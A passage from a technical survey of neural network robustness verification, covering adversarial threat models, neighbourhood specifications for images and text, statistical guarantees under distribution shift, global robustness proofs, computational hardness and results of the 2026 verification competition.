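Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the specification to let the network give any label the panel accepted for the original picture. The number of proved MNIST properties rose from 1,572 to 1,682, a 7% increase. They conclude that the usual property can be too conservative. Their figures give this only limited support, since roughly nine in ten counterexamples were real errors even by the stricter check. But shrinking the radius wouldn't remove the rest, because some of the original digits are ambiguous.

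### Attackers who ignore the radius

Gilmer and colleagues question whether small changes matter for security. They sort attackers by which inputs they can submit. The most restricted attacker receives an ordinary input and may only change it in ways nobody can notice. Others may change an input visibly as long as they preserve its content, build a new one that doesn't look suspicious, or submit anything they like.

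"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes to an input unnoticeable. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to evade a program that recognises the broadcast, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border. Spammers design their pictures from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera.

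Researchers most often use the example of a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing stop signs even without an attacker.

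An attacker can even keep submitting unaltered inputs until the network gets one wrong. Some defences against small changes make this easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered inputs. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a network trained to resist small changes was preferable to an ordinary network only if attackers using such changes were present at least 7.1% of the time.

They also tried visible changes on what was then the best MNIST defence, which other researchers had failed to break at a radius of 0.3. The defence failed every time they altered only the background pixels, which left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled it, typically after about six tries.

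Bloomfield and colleagues take a similar view of autonomous vehicles. They hold that pointwise robustness provides no evidence for the robustness of the system, and that some vision networks may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. They recommend writing new specifications that contribute to a safety argument.

Defenders of robustness to small changes can answer that it is a minimum requirement. Tramèr and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that a classifier should resist imperceptible changes. A network that changes its answer in response to one has learned something wrong, even if no attacker would exploit it. A failed robustness check is therefore more informative than a passed one, which shows only that the network meets the minimum.

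Another defence is that the problem is a good place to develop methods. Goodfellow, who helped to introduce the problem in 2014, also co-wrote the critique, which describes the original formulation as a toy problem meant to be easy to evaluate. He maintains that basic research on small changes may later help security. By 2018, however, the best solutions simply optimised for the chosen distance, and Gilmer and colleagues report that they didn't seem to work against other kinds of attack. The verifiers have carried over better, since they can handle any neighbourhood that suitable constraints can describe.

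Sensor noise is a more practical reason to certify small neighbourhoods, because it changes each pixel by a small amount. But sensor noise is random, and Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise rarely produces an adversarial example, so ordinary testing may already address most of the risk from noise.

### Neighbourhoods made of camera movements

A neighbourhood can also describe a physical change directly. For a rotation, its size is an angle, and it contains the picture at every angle up to that limit. The one-pixel shift that was far away in pixel distance is a small change when measured as a shift. But building such a neighbourhood requires a formula or program that computes how the picture changes with the angle, and the verifier needs bounds on the result.

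The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for a camera on an indoor robot. Its networks sort colour images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 object classes. Each scene is a dense 3D point cloud, from which a program can compute what the camera would see from a slightly different position. The benchmark moves the camera along one axis or turns it about another. The program records each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, and the verifier must prove that the label stays the same for every image within those limits.

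The movements are tiny, smaller than those a robot's camera makes whenever a motor vibrates. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres, or a hundredth of a millimetre, and 0.00025 degrees as examples. The rotation would move the camera's aim by about 0.04 millimetres on a wall 10 metres away. If the picture spanned 56 degrees from side to side, each pixel would cover one degree and the rotation would be one four-thousandth of a pixel.

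For comparison, the robot-manipulation test in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) moves the camera by up to 12 centimetres and turns it by up to 12 degrees. Covering that range with adjacent certificates of the MetaRoom sizes would take 12,000 intervals for movement along one axis and 48,000 for rotation about one axis. Covering every combination of the two would take 576 million certificates for a single scene.

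Part of the difficulty comes from the conversion to pixel limits. The camera has only one way to move, but the limits let each of the picture's 5,376 colour values vary independently. Where a dark table meets a bright wall, a one-pixel movement could turn every pixel along the edge from dark to bright, so the neighbourhood would include pictures with every mixture of dark and bright pixels along that edge. Most of these pictures don't match any camera position, but the network has to classify them all correctly. A verifier that kept track of the camera position could avoid this, but its calculation would be harder. The benchmark simplifies earlier research for a competition with time limits, so its radii aren't the limit of what can be certified, but they show how little a certificate for "camera movement" may cover.

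### Neighbourhoods from a generative model

Nobody has a simple formula for rain or for the variety of human handwriting, but a generative model, a network that produces images, can take the place of one. Another benchmark from the competition, by the Marabou verifier team, joins such a model to an MNIST classifier. The model takes a digit and a short list of numbers describing a distortion, in this case a slant, and passes the slanted digit to the classifier. The neighbourhood is a ball in the space of those lists, centred on a typical distortion for that digit. The verifier treats the two networks as one and must prove that the classifier correctly classifies every digit generated from the ball.

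This avoids the impossible mixtures of pixels in MetaRoom, because every picture in the neighbourhood is one that the model can produce. But the guarantee depends on the model. If the model never produces a certain kind of slant, the certificate doesn't cover that slant, and if it renders some slants badly, the classifier has to read those bad images correctly too. The radius also has no physical unit, so an engineer can't tell from it how many degrees of slant a certificate covers. Someone has to establish by ordinary testing that the generated pictures resemble real ones. Researchers who verify camera-guided controllers with a generative model of the camera face the same problem.

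### Boxes around sentences

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Programs that classify sentences usually convert each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. A verifier can put a neighbourhood around an embedding, as it does around an image, but most points in that neighbourhood don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. They found that small balls around embeddings are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences, so a high rate of successful proofs may be weak evidence of robustness on real text.

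Their alternative derives the neighbourhood from data. They take a sentence, generate variants with the same meaning, compute all the embeddings, and enclose them in a shape. The tightest convex shape would be ideal but takes too much computation in many dimensions, so they use boxes. In their experiments, these regions were easier to verify than plain balls and more likely to contain new variants, partly because of their better size and partly because of their better shape.

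The competition includes this in its safeNLP benchmark. One of the benchmark's two data sets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which matters because EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. The other contains medical questions. Each sentence has variants with altered characters or words, or variants that a language model has completely rephrased. The neighbourhood of a sentence is the smallest box that contains its variants in a 30-dimensional embedding space. The verifier has to prove that a small network with 128 hidden units assigns every point in the box to the right class.

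Only the listed variants are certain to be inside the box. The guarantee also covers a new phrasing of the question if its embedding falls inside, and Casadio and colleagues can estimate how often that happens by generating more variants. Nobody can list all the sentences in a box, because there is no way to turn an arbitrary point back into text. The box also includes combinations of coordinates that none of the variants have.

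A box can also contain sentences whose meaning differs from the original's. In one example from Casadio and colleagues, the language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which no longer asks if the listener is human. If the embedding of that sentence lies in the box, the certificate guarantees that the network misclassifies it. This is excessive invariance in text. It is harder to spot than an altered digit because a person can look at a picture from a neighbourhood but can't read a point in a 30-dimensional box.

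The proof starts from the embedding, so it doesn't cover the much larger language model that computes the embedding. One suggested use of the benchmark's small verified network is to filter questions before they reach a larger system. The guarantee doesn't apply to a question phrased so that its embedding falls outside every box.

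## From certified points to future inputs

Suppose a team has certified its network on a test set and concludes that the network will be safe in use. Written out, the argument is short:

1. The network is robust at these test inputs, with a stated radius.
2. Future inputs will resemble the test inputs.
3. Therefore the network will be robust at future inputs.

The proofs establish the first premise one input at a time, and a benchmark in the annual competition might cover a hundred images, according to Ladner and colleagues. The second premise is usually true in the everyday sense that tomorrow's photographs of cars will look much like today's. But a certificate applies to a new input only if that input lies inside a certified neighbourhood, and a new photograph can look similar to a certified one and still lie outside its neighbourhood.

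The second premise is almost always false for images if "resemble" means "lie within the certified radius of". It may be true if "resemble" means "come from the same source as", but then it only supports a conclusion about how often the network is robust.

### The space between certified neighbourhoods

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. A certificate with a radius of 2 brightness steps out of 255 covers a box that is 4/255 wide in every dimension. The box fills (4/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³, of the space of all possible images. Certifying all 10,000 test images would cover at most about 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹ of that space.

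We can't conclude from the boxes' tiny share of the input space that they cover few real photographs, because nearly all of that space consists of images that look like static, which no camera will ever take. If real photographs fill only a small part of the space, ten thousand boxes could in principle cover much of that part.

A new photograph lands in a box only if all 3,072 of its values are within two steps of those in the same test photograph. Even if the new photograph were so similar to a test photograph that each value had a 99% chance of being that close, the chance that all of them were would be 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 in 100 trillion, assuming the values varied independently. Neighbouring pixels vary together, so the real chance would be higher, but a photograph of a different car in a different street has no realistic chance of matching.

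Full coverage is a more sensible aim for a network with few inputs. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that recommend manoeuvres to avoid collisions between aircraft, has five inputs. Dividing each input's range into 20 intervals gives 3.2 million boxes, which a verifier could work through. The same division for a CIFAR-10 network would give about 10³⁹⁹⁷ boxes. Even with five inputs, some boxes would contain a boundary between two answers, so no verifier could certify them.

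### What a random sample of certificates supports

Bastani and colleagues treat the test set as a random sample from the distribution that future inputs will come from. They define two statistics, both based on ρ, the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer:

- **Adversarial frequency** is the probability that a randomly drawn input has a ρ of at most ε.
- **Adversarial severity** is the average ρ of the inputs for which this happens.

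*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a single-input classifier for which adversarial frequency and severity are easy to compute. Its training data are five numbers, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. The trained classifier gets all five right and switches class at about 0.695, so the values of ρ are 0.695, 0.395, 0.295, 0.005 and 0.305. If these five numbers were the sample, two of them would be within 0.3 of the boundary, so at ε = 0.3 the adversarial frequency would be 40% and the severity 0.15, the mean of 0.295 and 0.005. At ε = 0.1, the frequency would be 20% and the severity 0.005.

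A smaller severity is worse, because the adversarial examples are closer. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important, since a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time.

Most recent work reports certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies as robust within a stated radius. Inputs on which the verifier reaches no conclusion count as failures, so certified accuracy can understate the network's robustness on the test set.

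One network, discussed further in the next section, has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For n independent draws, the probability that the two differ by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% with n = 10,000 gives a t of about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. So with 95% confidence, the true certified accuracy for inputs from this distribution is between 64.7% and 67.4%.

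This conclusion applies to future inputs, whether or not they are near a test image. It is an estimate of how many future inputs would be certified themselves. If an image is chosen at random and an attacker then changes it by no more than the certified radius, the network still classifies at least 64.7% of such images correctly, which an ordinary test score can't guarantee. Bloomfield and colleagues' claim that pointwise robustness provides no evidence of system robustness seems too strong if the certificates come from a random sample of the inputs the system will meet in use.

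Still, the result is a rate, so it doesn't identify which inputs are safe, and about a third of inputs have no certificate. The calculation also assumes that the test images played no part in choosing the network. If a team trains fifty networks and publishes the one that scores best on those images, that score is probably too high.

Safety arguments usually need failure rates close to zero, which can be bounded with a simpler calculation called the rule of three. Suppose a verifier certifies the correct answer for all n independent inputs. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. If all of 10,000 inputs are certified, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

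For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, or 108,000 an hour, a failure rate of 0.03% would allow about 32 failures an hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires three million results without a failure, and consecutive video frames are too similar to count as independent.

### Shifted distributions and chosen inputs

Both calculations require independent inputs from the same distribution as the test set. Suppose 90% of the test photographs were taken by day and 10% at night, and the certified accuracy is 70% by day and 30.4% at night. The overall certified accuracy is then 66.04%. If the system moves to a place where half the photographs are taken at night, that figure falls to 50.2%. The drop of 15.84 points is more than ten times the margin of 1.4 points, even though every proof is still valid and the network hasn't changed. A larger test set with the same mixture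 wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the certified accuracy for that mixture.

Changes that wouldn't trouble a person can also greatly reduce a network's accuracy. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) lists noise, blurring and small movements of the image among the changes that often do this. Inputs can also fail to be independent, for instance when a system's actions determine which inputs it receives next.

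The percentage is irrelevant if an attacker can choose the image as well as the alteration. An attacker with a copy of the network can try images in private until the network gets one wrong, then submit that image every time, so the failure rate is 100% whatever the rate for random inputs.

Some patterns carry over to new data. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), accuracy after a shift is often linearly related to accuracy before it, and the agreement between several models can predict accuracy on new data without labels. These patterns are useful for estimates, but they were observed in past shifts and may not hold for the next one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method with guarantees for finite samples, assumes less about the data. It still requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new data together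 would not change their joint probability, and a shift can break this assumption too.

### Certificates for a shifted distribution

Kumar and colleagues assume a limit on how much the two distributions differ, rather than assuming they are identical. They measure this difference by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance you would have to move the inputs of one distribution to turn it into the other. They can define the distance between two pictures by the size of a visible change. For colour shifts, it is how much you would have to rescale red, green and blue to turn one picture into the other.

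The method makes a random change to every input before the network classifies it. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. The random change turns each picture into a spread of possible pictures. If two pictures are similar, their spreads overlap, and the expected accuracy on them can differ by no more than the part that doesn't overlap.
2. If the random changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that part is at most erf(d / (2√2·σ)) for two pictures at distance d, where erf is the error function from statistics.
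3. This curve flattens as d grows, so its average over many pairs of pictures is never more than its value at the average distance. The accuracy can therefore fall by at most erf(ε / (2√2·σ)) when the distribution shifts by a Wasserstein distance of ε.

A shift of a tenth of σ can lower accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points, and a shift of σ by at most about 38. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs by changing their colour, hue, brightness and saturation. One version of the method, which picks a colour channel at random, guaranteed an accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

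Such a certificate can cover changes far too large for any pixel radius, but its assumptions are strict. The distance between two examples is infinite if their labels differ or if the chosen transformation can't turn one into the other. If trucks make up 10% of the test photographs and 11% of the photographs in use, the Wasserstein distance is infinite and the certificate guarantees nothing. A colour certificate also guarantees nothing if even one photograph in a thousand shows rain. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their predefined distances may not suit complicated shifts, and leave weather patterns to future research.

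The method also covers attacks, measuring changes to images by Euclidean distance. The limit applies to the average change, so an attacker may leave most images alone and concentrate on the most vulnerable. The result guarantees overall accuracy but not that any one answer will stay the same.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) connects this approach to neural network verifiers. It bounds the average loss after a shift using the size of the shift, the sensitivity of the loss to the network's output, and the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. A sound verifier can supply this constant. Kumar and colleagues avoided using the network's Lipschitz constant because it becomes extremely large for deep networks, which makes the bounds weak. Both methods also require someone to specify how far the future distribution will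 move, because no proof about the network can determine this.

### Certifying each input on arrival

The coverage argument doesn't apply if the system computes a new certificate for each input as it arrives, because the test set then doesn't have to cover future inputs. Exact verifiers are usually too slow for this, but *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes it practical by computing one Lipschitz bound for the whole network in advance. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, an answer with margin m stays the same under any change to the input smaller than m/L. Checking an input takes one run of the network and a few comparisons.

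The small network from the second section has units h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and margin h₁ − h₂ + 1.5. The first layer stretches Euclidean distances by a factor of √2, the ReLUs never increase them, and the final subtraction multiplies them by at most √2, so L is 2. At the input (1, 0) the margin is 1.5, which gives a radius of 0.75, the true distance to the boundary. At (−1, 0) the margin and radius are the same, but the boundary is about 1.77 away. A single bound must hold where the function is steepest, so the radius it gives is smaller than necessary where the function is flatter.

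Such bounds are too large to be useful for normally trained networks. Leino and colleagues therefore added an output meaning "not certified", which scores highest whenever the margin is too small. This output is never the correct label, so training pushes the network towards answers that are both right and certifiable. Their certified accuracy on MNIST was 63% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. They also proved that whenever separate local bounds certify a finite set of points, some network can certify the same points with one global bound, though training might not find that network.

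This fixes the coverage problem, and distribution shift can't invalidate the certificates. If an attacker has already altered the input, but by no more than the certified radius, the original image also lies in the certified neighbourhood, so the attack didn't change the network's answer.

But a certificate doesn't show that the network's answer is right, and new inputs have no labels to check it against. The certificate also doesn't show whether the certified radius covers the changes that matter.

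The system also needs a rule for what to do when it can't certify its answer. In the MNIST example, 37% of the test digits lacked a certified correct answer. A mail-sorting machine can send unclear envelopes to a clerk, but a car in traffic may have no similar fallback. If the system refuses to answer when it has no certificate, an attacker can trigger refusals by pushing inputs towards the decision boundary. But operators can measure the refusal rate without labels, so a sudden rise could warn them that conditions have changed.

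When inputs are certified as they arrive, the certifier is part of the running system, and its bugs can produce false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several bugs in the certifier by Leino and colleagues. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. The certifier then computed bounds on these constants that were far too small, and it gave the network a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. A second bug made the certifier accept any input whose scores were all equal as robust at any radius, although such an input lies on the decision boundary.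 Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct with Dafny, a tool for verifying programs.

### Global robustness

Another way to deal with unseen inputs is to prove robustness for all of them before the system goes into use. The strict version requires the same label for any two inputs within distance ε of each other, so it fails at every decision boundary. On a connected input space, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet this requirement. Any two inputs can be joined by a chain of inputs in which each is less than ε from the next, and since the label can't change between neighbors, they must all have the same label.

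Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile, but their objection only defeats a guarantee that covers every input with one fixed ε. The published definition they start from guarantees, for any input, that the prediction is constant in some set around it, and it lets that set vary in size. A certifier that refuses to answer near a decision boundary also doesn't offer a guarantee for every input.

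They also note that a property can apply to every conceivable input, to inputs that satisfy known constraints, or to inputs from a distribution. This choice can determine whether the property holds. If numbers between 0.4 and 0.7 never occurred, their one-input classifier would satisfy the strict property for every ε below 0.3. But nobody can write down the constraint that separates real photographs from other arrays of pixels.

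Leino and colleagues fix the definition by letting the network abstain. Two inputs within ε of each other must get the same label unless the network abstains on at least one of them. Certifying each input on arrival with radius ε/2, and abstaining when certification fails, guarantees this. If two such inputs both get labels, their midpoint lies in both certified neighbourhoods, so both labels must match the label at the midpoint. A network that always abstains satisfies the property trivially, so the property is of little use without a measure of accuracy.

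The confidence-based version uses the network's own confidence instead. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, distinguish two forms:

- **Asymmetric.** If the confidence at one input exceeds a threshold τ, every input within ε must get the same label.
- **Symmetric.** Two inputs within ε of each other must get the same label if the confidence exceeds τ at both.

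Athavale and colleagues show the difference with a network that has one input x and gives its two classes the scores x and 0. The label changes at x = 0, and confidence reaches 75% at about x = ±1.1. Two confident inputs with different labels are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric property holds at ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails because the network is 75% confident at 1.1 but gives the other label at −0.4, with about 60% confidence. The symmetric form makes sense if the system rejects answers below the threshold or sends them to a person.

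Both forms avoid the failure at decision boundaries, because confidence is low there. A constant classifier can still satisfy them. They also allow a new kind of useless network, one whose confidence never reaches the threshold and which therefore satisfies them automatically.

### Proofs about two inputs at once

In a pointwise problem, one input is fixed and its label is known, so the verifier only has to track the altered copy of that input. In a global problem, both inputs vary, and a violation is a pair of inputs that the network labels differently. The verifier works with two copies of the network and a constraint that keeps their inputs within ε of each other. This doubles the number of inputs and ReLUs and squares the number of possible on/off patterns. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's standard file format couldn't describe a property that uses the same network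 several times until a new version came out in 2026.

The main difficulty is keeping track of how close the two runs are. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1. If the verifier computes a separate range for each run, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2 in both. These ranges allow the two sums to differ by as much as 2, although the true difference is at most 0.2.

Athavale and colleagues avoid this loss by writing the two versions of an input in terms of shared and separate variables. In their example, the first is 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and the second is 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c, where a, b and c can each be anything from −1 to 1. Both expressions cover the range from 0 to 1, but their difference, 0.05(b − c), stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Their tool, TwoSafe, tracks both runs, and a separate bound on their difference, layer by layer. It then uses linear programming to check whether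 two confident answers could differ. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the problem into overlapping parts, because parts that didn't overlap could separate the two inputs of a pair and miss a violation.

The researchers tried it on four networks. The thresholds below are the lowest for which they obtained a proof at ε = 0.001, among tested values of 60% and above:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
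|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will pass the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 60% | 60% |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 90% | 80% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 70% | 60% |
| Recognising human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 60% | 60% |

For the confidence-based property, Athavale and colleagues put the limit of earlier tools at tens of neurons. The tool they compared with their own had only been tested on networks with up to 15 ReLUs, and on the three larger networks it ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* that the best algorithms for global robustness could already handle up to several thousand neurons.

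The activity network gives the strongest result, because the proof covers the entire normalised input space. At ε = 0.01, which is 1/200 of each sensor's range, no two neighbouring inputs can get different labels if the network's confidence exceeds 90% at both. The proof took about 11 seconds and needed no test points or assumptions about future data. At a confidence threshold of 60%, TwoSafe found a counterexample.

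The ACAS Xu result is less global than the term suggests, because Athavale and colleagues confined three of the five inputs to narrow intervals. Even so, the symmetric proof at 60% took almost two hours and 168,798 splits. The ACAS Xu network was also the only one for which their quick check found no input that reached the required confidence, so some of those guarantees may hold only because no such input exists. And 500 ReLUs is very few for an image classifier. Tjeng and colleagues verified a network almost a hundred times larger in 2017, though only one image at a time.

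## How the cost of verification grows

An exact verifier can take a very long time on a single image because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex*. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

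Verifying a network means deciding whether a counterexample exists. You can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network once, but finding one can be hard. You can prove this by expressing a problem already known to be hard as a question about a network.

### A logic puzzle written as a network

The usual choice is 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that are either true or false. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". Solving it means choosing values for the variables that make every clause true.

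Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that the negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with literals a, b and c, one ReLU is enough to compute whether it is true:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. To check the whole puzzle, the network subtracts the ReLUs of all the clauses from 1. The result, y₁, is 1 only if every clause is true.

For example, take the clauses "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The first output is then:

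y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

At (1, 1, 0) the second ReLU outputs 1, so y₁ is 0 and the puzzle is unsolved. At (1, 0, 0) both ReLUs output 0, so y₁ is 1 and the puzzle is solved.

There is still a loophole, because a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, every literal is 0.5 and every clause adds up to 1.5, so y₁ is 1 even for a puzzle with no solution. The network therefore needs a device that rejects such inputs. Two ReLUs per variable can do this:

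d(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

The function d(x) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A second output, y₂, sums d(x) over all the variables, so it is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

A verifier must now prove that no input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof shows that the puzzle has none. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The difficulty arises even in a small network with a single hidden layer.

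Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind in the 2026 verification competition. It turns 100 random puzzles, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable, into networks. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, even though 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of values. NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Because of it, nobody should expect a verifier that is always both exact and fast, but it is little help in predicting how long a particular photograph will take to verify.

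### What makes a query hard

Branch and bound can double the number of cases each time it splits an unstable neuron, so 40 unstable neurons could produce up to 2⁴⁰ cases, or about 10¹². At a million cases a second, checking them all would take almost 13 days. With 60 unstable neurons, it would take about 36,500 years.

These figures are upper limits, because a verifier stops splitting a case once it has proved the property there. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues obtained a definite result for every test image on an MNIST network. A query with hundreds of unstable neurons can still be feasible if the bounds are tight enough for the verifier to rule out most cases early.

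The number of unstable neurons depends on the neighbourhood as well as on the network. In the two-ReLU network from the second section, both sums are 1 at the input (1, 0), and each can change by up to twice the radius. Below a radius of 0.5, both neurons are always on, so the network is linear there and the proof takes one line. Above 0.5, both are unstable, and the proof has to cover up to four cases.

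The number of inputs that can change matters for a similar reason. In the first section's example, tiny changes to 100,000 inputs moved a unit's sum by 7, which is enough to switch many units on or off. Changing one of those inputs, even from 0 to 1, moves the sum by only about 0.01.

A benchmark called ReluSplitter shows that two networks can compute the same function and still differ in difficulty. Its program takes a network and a property, and rewrites the network so that more of its neurons are unstable. It's easy to see how this is possible. A ReLU that is always on passes its sum z along unchanged. So does this pair of ReLUs, for any number t:

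ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t

If t lies in the middle of the range of z, both new ReLUs are unstable. The network still computes the same function, so its true robustness is unchanged, but a verifier now has more ReLUs to split. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools solved all 120 queries in this benchmark, while four others solved fewer than half.

Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. It affects the time and memory needed to compute each bound, but the number of bounds a proof needs depends much more on the perturbation radius, how many inputs can change and how many neurons are unstable.

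### Results from the 2026 competition

The competition runs every tool on cloud computers that cost the same. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query, and the limits for one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours. Each benchmark counts equally towards the final score, however many queries it has. In 2026, the regular track had 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks, each of which had received votes from at least half of the participants.

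α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 queries solved, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The next three were Vibecheck with 3,108, PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools again combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second in its first year. They say that one component, a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, may be new, but the rest are established methods. Vibecheck's result is therefore better evidence that strong verifiers have become quick to build than that the underlying problem has become easier.

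The 94% needs some care. About a third of the queries come from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters each, and the winner solved all of them. It solved 91% of the rest. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which tries an attack and then linear relaxation without any splitting, solved 46% of the track, so many of the queries aren't hard. Results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

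| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
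| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The lattice networks have a special structure and only two inputs, which helps explain why 67 million parameters did not make them hard to verify. Most of the weights in the traffic sign networks can only be −1 or +1. Every query that any tool solved for those networks ended in a counterexample, so the traffic sign row contains no proofs.

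It is hard to say how much the tools improved in a year, because totals from the two years aren't comparable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scoring and choice of computers, but the regular track had only 16 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year among their ideas for the future.

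The two reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so its rankings can be compared. It came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, with PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck among those ahead of it. This suggests that its rivals made some progress, though NeuralSAT also lost points for wrong answers in 2026.

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has clearly become faster since 2017. When researchers first verified them, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Part of this gain must come from faster hardware, but the networks are the same.

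### VGG-16 and vision transformers

Although VGG-16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers in the competition, α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 query but fewer than two-thirds of the transformer queries. Much of the difference comes from the neighbourhood each query covers. Some VGG-16 queries allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Every transformer query allows all 3,072 values to change by one brightness step.

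VGG-16 queries also had a longer time limit, 20 minutes on average against 100 seconds for transformer queries. The transformer benchmark excludes every image for which a strong attack found an adversarial example and every image that a simple method could certify, so its queries are harder than a random sample would be.

Because this filtering left almost no counterexamples in the set, a tool that wrongly declares properties proved may go unnoticed, a risk noted in the benchmark's description. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than any other tool, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so its proofs need independent confirmation.

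Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, then uses a mechanism called attention to replace each patch's numbers with a weighted average over all the patches. Attention computes these weights from the picture itself, so it multiplies together quantities that all change with the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights.

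Simple bounds are loose for such products. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x × x is never negative, but a verifier that treats the two factors as independent has to allow for −1 × 1 and gets a lower bound of −1.

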